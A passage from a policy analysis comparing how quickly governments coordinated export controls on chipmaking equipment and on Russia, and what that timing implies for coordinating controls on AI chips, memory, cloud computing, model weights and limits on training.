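The Commission had limited power to add items to the common list. Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets it amend the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar bodies. The Commission normally waits for those bodies to agree on a change.

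On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as enough, although the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) states that some of these controls were not yet on the Wassenaar list.

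| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission raises the idea in a white paper | 24 January 2024 | |
| Member states report that all of them accept | 23 May 2025 | 485 |
| Commission adopts the new list | 8 September 2025 | 108 |
| Parliament's deadline for objections | 8 November 2025 | 61 |
| Entry into force | 15 November 2025 | 7 |

The list could take effect without a vote in favour, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, could only object. Of the 661 days, 485 passed between the white paper and the member states' acceptance, before the Commission acted, though the member states may not have been negotiating all that time.

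This route required consensus among 27 states instead of 42. Any EU government could have held up the new entries by refusing to accept them, but none was as hostile to the other members as Russia was to the rest of the 42.

The legal argument is plausible, but an exporter could argue that a state has not accepted a commitment as a Wassenaar member if Wassenaar never adopted it. According to WorldECR, the Commission holds that the EU cannot adopt uniform controls independently of the multilateral bodies, except on surveillance technology.

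The new entries form a "500 series", named after the numbers in their codes. Quantum computers are 4A506 on the EU list and 4A906 on the American one. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) also lists dry etching tools, scanning electron microscopes, EUV masks, deposition equipment, and computers that contain certain advanced chips. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries, effective 16 December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

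For immersion lithography, the EU adopted the limits from the first Dutch order, including the 1.50 nm overlay limit, according to the Commission's presentation *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. The Dutch government had since widened its own control, so the EU control was already narrower than the Dutch one when it took effect.

No public record shows when Russia blocked the first of these proposals. The American rule came 645 days after the end of the December 2022 plenary, the first after the invasion, and the EU list came 1,080 days after it. The EU took 345 days to implement the changes that Wassenaar members agreed on in December 2024. At that speed, a decision in December 2022 would have applied in the EU from November 2023, so the veto may have delayed the EU controls by about two years. This estimate assumes that the proposals were ready in 2022 and that only Russia objected.

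### Proposals for something more permanent

When each country adopts the same text separately, nobody is responsible for updating it. One proposed remedy is "Wassenaar minus one", which would continue the arrangement without Russia. According to CSIS, supporters would rather keep a working secretariat and control list than start again. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes the national controls of 2024 as an early step towards such a body, but adds that the members would need to align their strategies.

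Russia could block its own exclusion and probably would, because it values the international status that membership brings and the power to veto proposals that could harm it, according to an analysis cited by WorldECR (2024). Excluding Russia would also leave the annual calendar unchanged, and some members would still see China mainly as a market.

Kevin Wolf, the former American official who testified about the gaps in the allied rules, has argued for a new plurilateral regime among the countries that supply the technology. It would need fewer members and could pursue strategic aims that fit poorly into bodies founded to stop the spread of weapons. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* notes that chip companies have their own reason to want a new regime, because it might let them plan investments over the long term.

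Suppliers lose the most from controls, so they may be the hardest countries to get to agree. The Dutch and American governments still disagree about what the controls are for. A formal regime could also give each member a veto over changes that the others can now make without its consent, and it would take time to set up, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did.

The Trump administration has instead built a looser group, Pax Silica, to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the United States signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports eleven signatories. India joined in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins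 US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

By 25 June 2026 the Pax Silica group had 24 members, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The European Commission signed the group's declaration for the EU that day. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security. The declaration is a political promise to cooperate, without a common control list or a duty to refuse licences, so the Dutch government could join while it was opposing the MATCH Act.

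Pax Silica could still give officials a place to discuss controls, but its agenda is much broader. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under the initiative that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government might support those policies and still want to sell equipment to China.

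### Germany and South Korea

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan do not control every important part of the supply chain. CSIS (2025) lists Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as also holding key chokepoints. In Germany, Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers for ASML's EUV machines. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are among the main producers of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI processors, and other South Korean companies make deposition tools that could partly replace American or Japanese ones.

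Germany has mostly acted through national controls and then through the EU. It qualified for the American exception for quantum computers on the first day, but its national controls did not cover everything in the American rule. By 15 November 2025 at the latest, it also controlled immersion machines and the deposition tools on the EU list. German parts that go into an ASML machine leave Europe under a Dutch licence. The Dutch order does not apply to what German companies sell directly to China, so the coordinating countries still need German officials to control those sales.

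South Korea followed later. On 6 December 2024, four days after the United States updated its table without adding South Korea, the trade ministry proposed controls on 21 items, including quantum computers and 3D printing, according to The Asia Business Daily. Global Trade Alert records that the ministry published the final decree on 28 February 2025, which was 175 days after the American rule. The licence exception may have encouraged this, but the ministry referred to discussions in the international export control regimes.

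In July 2026 the South Korean government proposed controls much closer to the Dutch and Japanese ones. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), an update from a Seoul law firm, lists lithography machines outside the existing entry, EUV pellicles, and deposition tools for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium. It also lists plasma deposition in gaps below 25 nm, a limit the Dutch and Japanese governments had used in 2023. The proposal adopts the EU's numbering, changing 3B901 to 3B501, for example. The ministry expected the changes to take effect on 1 September 2026.

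The same proposal would tighten South Korea's control on AI chips. The existing entry covers a chip only if it has both high computing performance and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The new entry would drop the test for connection speed, so a designer could no longer avoid the control by slowing the connection.

### How speed changes as the group grows

The first Dutch control on immersion machines gives a rough comparison, because other governments later adopted similar entries:

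| Who had a control | From | Days after the US rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | 329 |
| All 27 EU countries | 15 November 2025 | 1,135 |
| South Korea (planned) | 1 September 2026 | 1,425 |

Extending the control from the Netherlands to the whole EU took more than twice as long as the first round, but the Dutch and Japanese controls applied throughout that time. Countries using parallel controls don't have to wait for a slow member, as they would under a consensus rule.

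What matters for keeping a new machine out of China is when the last country able to supply it acts. If $S$ is the set of supplier countries and $T_i$ is the time country $i$ needs, the market closes at

$$T = \max_{i \in S} T_i$$

For new immersion machines, $S$ contains only the Netherlands and Japan, so $T$ is 329 days. The other EU countries help limit resale but do not change this number. For deposition tools, $S$ may also include South Korea, in which case the gap could last up to 1,425 days, even if every other supplier acts within a year.

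The formula leaves out how governments react to one another. A government may refuse to impose controls until the governments of competing suppliers promise to do the same, as Dutch and Japanese worries about foreign competitors suggest. Each additional supplier country then makes an agreement harder to reach.

But size alone does not explain the delays. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 24 members in 195 days, because joining did not require a government to restrict its own companies' exports. The timing of export controls also depended partly on which governments had a reason to hurry. South Korea and most EU countries make no immersion machines, and they faced much less American pressure over the machines than the Netherlands did. They might have acted sooner if the control had depended on them.

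## What the case implies for coordination on AI inputs

The three governments agreed within four months and had binding rules within eleven, but they were restricting machines made by only a few companies in allied countries. Much the same is true of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. Controls on cloud computing and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) would be harder to coordinate, because cloud computing involves many more countries and China is a leading supplier of model weights. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder still, because China would have to consent to it.

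### What made the first round quick

Six conditions helped:

- few suppliers: only ASML and Nikon sell immersion machines, so two governments could close the market
- allied governments: the Netherlands and Japan both rely on the United States for their defence
- existing executive powers: neither government needed a new statute
- years of prior talks: American officials had been raising Dutch lithography exports since 2018
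- American leverage: Dutch and Japanese companies depend on American parts, software and tools
- no need for the target's consent: China could retaliate, but it had no vote

All six conditions also held in the later rounds, yet the Dutch response took between 120 and 329 days. The conditions made quick coordination possible but did not guarantee it. How much work officials had done before the American rule probably explains more of the difference between rounds.

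Coordination seems to depend most on having few suppliers and not needing the target's consent. With enough time, a government can pass a law or start talks, but it can't easily reduce the number of countries that make a product or persuade a rival to agree to something that puts it at a disadvantage.

The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to pressure allies. Casey points out that the rule can also help a cooperative government that has no legal power to control an item itself, or that would rather have Washington take the blame.

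But the more the United States uses this leverage, the more reason foreign companies have to avoid American technology. Soon after the October 2022 rule, CSIS warned that Japanese, South Korean and European companies might "design out" American parts. It quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that Chinese customers could already find alternatives to some American tools in Japan and Europe.

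### Chips, memory, cloud computing and model weights

| Input | States whose agreement matters most | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Few factories, strong American leverage | Smuggling and resale through many countries |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Three main producers, all from allied countries | South Korean companies' factories in China |
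| Cloud computing | United States and the states that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore | Data centres need American chips | Many providers, and hosts that are not all allies |
| Model weights | United States, China | Few leading developers | China is a supplier, and copying is easy |

AI chips are the input most like the equipment case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 fabs make them and concludes that monitoring the supply is comparatively easy. The United States can also act alone, since nearly all advanced fabs use American tools. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to restrict what chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could sell to Huawei, without needing their governments to adopt or endorse the control.

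It is much harder to control where the chips go afterwards. Immersion machines are few and need regular visits from ASML's engineers, whereas AI chips sell by the million, are small enough to smuggle and need far less attention from the manufacturer. The relevant states therefore include those through which someone could resell the chips. In November 2026 the United States, citing the risk of diversion, began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, exempting American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

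Controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory requires fewer governments to cooperate. The main producers are South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron. The United States already controls exports of this memory, so South Korea is the main partner it needs. South Korea has adopted past export controls at very different speeds. It restricted exports to Russia within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but took 175 days to follow the American rule on quantum computers and other technologies. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large factories in China, which the Chinese government could target in retaliation.

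A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China by renting cloud servers in another country. The United States restricted this remote access on 19 November 2026, 1,504 days after the October 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

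Under the new control, a chip exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work across several sites.

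The United States wrote this rule alone and gave almost no notice. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions. But the rule depends on what exporters and data centre operators know about their customers, which a Malaysian or Brazilian regulator can check more easily than an American one. These host governments would have to watch an industry whose customers are mostly abroad, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments had to watch a few manufacturers at home.

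Among AI inputs, model weights differ most from chipmaking equipment. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

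This was about as fast as an export control can be, because no other government had to agree. It stopped people from using Anthropic's models but could not restrict comparable models from elsewhere. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It planned to let anyone download the model's weights by 27 July, and no government can recall weights once thousands of people have copies.

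The American control still denied foreign users capabilities that they could not get from a downloadable model. British and American government testers tried the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing. An agreement to keep such capabilities from becoming widely available would therefore need the participation of China, the country the equipment controls were meant to hold back.

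### The coalition against Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many more governments coordinated much faster. Takayama (2022), in *International Alignments for the Export Controls on Russia*, gives the main dates:

| Date in 2022 | Days since the invasion | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | The United States announces its controls, with 33 countries in step, itself included |
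| 25 February | 1 | Japan restricts exports of listed goods and other items, such as chips |
| 28 February | 4 | South Korea decides to restrict exports of listed goods |
| 8 April | 43 | Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein bring the total to 38 |

The American rule included two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for Russia. It exempted countries that committed to similar controls, and South Korea got its exemption on 4 March, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea’s Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022). As in December 2024, an ally could keep licensing its own companies' exports if it adopted similar controls. The bureau also needed its partners because many countries make aircraft parts, for example, without American technology, and only their own governments could control those.

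The war was clearly the main reason for the speed. South Korea had imposed no sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Governments had also done much of the work beforehand. The United States and the EU had set up a Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, with a working group on export controls, and EU officials said the contacts made there sped up the response. The European Commission had simulated several kinds of sanctions, including a full embargo.

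The controls on Russia were also easier to draft. Japan and South Korea could start with goods already on international control lists and stop licensing them for Russia, so nobody had to invent a new formula for feature size. Most exporters also had less to lose, because Russia was a far smaller market for chips and chipmaking equipment than China.

The resulting controls did not match well. A study that Casey cites found that the EU, the United States or both had sanctioned more than 35% of all product categories. Of these, only about half were sanctioned by both, 31% by the EU alone and 19% by the United States alone. The United States was still revising its rules to fit those of its partners in February 2023, a year after the invasion.

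The Russian case shows that a crisis can cut the time needed to coordinate export controls from months to days, even among 38 countries. A crisis would help most with coordination on AI if it were visible and one country were plainly to blame. A dangerous model might not meet either condition, because governments could disagree about how dangerous it was and the developer might be American.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

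The Biden administration tried a much broader scheme in its last week in office. The rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required licences worldwide for certain AI chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands and Japan, could buy fairly freely. Most other countries needed licences, and China, Russia and similar destinations faced a presumption of denial.

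The rule took effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland, for instance, is in NATO and the EU but was not among the 18 countries.

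The government did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026. For 18 months, exporters knew that officials would not enforce it but were less sure about the parts that repeated older guidance. Morrison Foerster notes that the final withdrawal left some parts in place, including a worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The United States could issue the rule quickly because it didn't need any other government's agreement, but the rule was also easy to withdraw because no other government had written it into law. An American president can't repeal the Dutch order of 2023 or the Japanese ordinance. On this reading, the months the allies spent on their own legislation made the equipment controls more durable.

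The Trump administration disliked the Diffusion Rule itself and might have withdrawn it even if thirty allies had adopted matching rules. It also kept the American equipment controls, so a unilateral control can survive. The number of countries affected probably mattered too. The equipment controls mainly hurt one buyer and a handful of sellers, while the Diffusion Rule gave most of the world's governments, and the American companies that sell to them, a reason to object.

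### Denying a rival and restraining one's own developers

Export controls restrict what other countries can obtain. Some people also want governments to be able to limit how powerful AI becomes in their own countries, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what this might involve. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check one another's compliance.

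Coordinating limits on AI training would probably take longer than coordinating the equipment controls. The limits would hurt a country's own leading AI companies and everyone who hoped to benefit from their work. ASML lost some customers in 2023 but could sell the same machines elsewhere, whereas an AI developer barred from training its next model could not sell that model anywhere. Export control law also mainly covers what leaves the country, so many governments would need new powers over training at home.

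Verification is a bigger obstacle. Barnett argues that lasting restraint needs rivals to be able to check each other, because a country that slows down alone could fall behind. The Dutch government could read Japan's published rules and had little reason to suspect secret exports by Nikon. China and the United States would have to convince each other that they had no hidden data centres, including at military sites that neither would want to open to inspectors. They would also have to negotiate the terms.

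The June 2026 order is some evidence that restraint can be quick. The American government used existing powers to get Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw its best models worldwide at short notice. But the order concerned who could use finished models, and Anthropic could keep training new ones. The small number of companies involved would make a brief national halt easier, though a government might be reluctant to maintain one if China did not follow.

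Several proposals would use control of the chip supply to enforce restraint. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now and that advanced chip development and supply chains stay in a small group of countries. It also calls for research on devices that could verify a chip's location and the kind of work it does. If few states can make AI chips, an agreement among them could limit how many end up outside monitored data centres.

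*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an incentive through a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a state unless inspectors had found that it complied with safeguards. A state such as Brazil could then get chips by accepting inspections, and would lose access if it refused. The 2023 equipment controls offered China nothing comparable in return for changing its behaviour.

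The equipment case supports part of this argument. It shows that supplier states can agree to withhold something valuable and keep the agreement going for years. They would have to extend it to many more buyers, but they already have the licensing offices and much of the law.

However, supply controls put the most pressure on countries that do not make the chips. They would not by themselves restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips and buy a large share of them. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but both depend heavily on American protection and technology. Control of the supply chain could help the American government restrain its own developers only if it were already willing to restrain them.

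Chips that companies already own also limit what supply controls can achieve. Barnett expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips after they are sold. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but the trained model can run on a few. Cutting off supply would therefore do more to prevent the next generation of models than to stop people from using current ones.

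The two uses of the supply chain also conflict somewhat. The Dutch government fears that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. If that happened, an agreement based on a few suppliers would have to include China as a producer and would be harder to monitor. But if governments had sold China everything it wanted, it might already make far more AI chips of its own. The slow progress of China's lithography industry suggests that, so far, the controls have done more to keep production concentrated than to spread it.

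### Set beside the pace of AI

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI can reason its way through unfamiliar environments. Humans could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The launch and that score were at most 274 days apart, less than the 289 days Japan needed to bring its controls into force. One test can exaggerate how much AI has improved in general, but the models that officials had in mind at the start of such a process could be well out of date by the end.

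This matters a lot for rules that set a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this need falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is *r*, then after *t* days developers need less compute by a factor of

$$F = r^{t/365}$$

| Interval | Reduction at 3× a year | Reduction at 60× a year |
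|---|---|---|
| 112 days: political understanding | 1.4× | 3.5× |
| 289 days: Japanese controls in force | 2.4× | 26× |
| 329 days: Dutch controls in force | 2.7× | 40× |
| 609 days: Wassenaar without objections (hypothetical) | 6.3× | about 930× |

Suppose that on the day talks began, officials chose a limit meant to stop a certain dangerous capability, then took as long as the Dutch government did to make it law. By then, developers could reach the same capability with 37% of the compute at the lower estimate, or 2.5% at the higher one. The governments could set the limit lower to allow for this, or let officials adjust it without new legislation, but either would make the agreement harder to negotiate.

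Controls on equipment go out of date more slowly. An immersion machine remains useful for years, and better software does not change its wavelength or aperture. Such controls also take effect slowly, so they suit a government that wants to limit computing power several years from now, but they would do little in an emergency.

Governments could have less time to coordinate if AI began to do AI research by itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), puts about three months between AI that can match the best human AI researchers and AI that is vastly better than they are. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a probability of about 60% that, once AI has fully automated AI research, more than three years' worth of progress would take less than one year. Three months would be less than the 112 days of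 diplomacy in the semiconductor case, while a process lasting most of a year might leave just enough time for a first set of rules. Both forecasts rest on guesses about how much faster automated research would be.

### How far one case can carry

Governments are more likely to attempt coordination where they expect it to work. American officials picked lithography partly because only two allied countries sold the machines, so the case was unusually favourable from the start. Attempts that fail in private also leave few dates to measure. Coordinating controls on a randomly chosen AI input would probably take longer on average than the equipment case suggests, and some attempts would never succeed.

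All six conditions were present at once, so the case can't show how fast the governments would have moved if one condition had been missing. The Russian case shows that a large group can coordinate quickly when a war makes its members want the same thing, but it doesn't show what would happen if the group included a rival.

Any forecast for AI also depends on the choice of starting date. The equipment talks took months if counted from October 2022, but years if counted from 2018. The response to Russia took one day if counted from the invasion, but eight months if counted from the start of the Trade and Technology Council. The shorter times are a reasonable guide for inputs that officials have already discussed at length, such as AI chips, while the longer times are better for inputs on which talks have hardly begun, such as model weights.

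A rule can also be in force for a long time before it works. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, but the company kept getting advanced chips from foreign foundries that used American equipment. The United States took a year to extend the foreign direct product rule to those chips and another three months to tighten the extension. In June 2022 Takayama saw no clear sign that other suppliers were filling the gap in Russia, yet in 2026 the Dutch government was still changing its rules to stop evasion through Georgia and Kyrgyzstan.

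*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what officials must be able to do for the American chip controls to work: check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and keep restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. The Dutch government could manage without most of them because a lithography machine is large, rare and dependent on its maker. For AI chips, governments might publish matching rules within a year and still need several more years to find out where the chips are.
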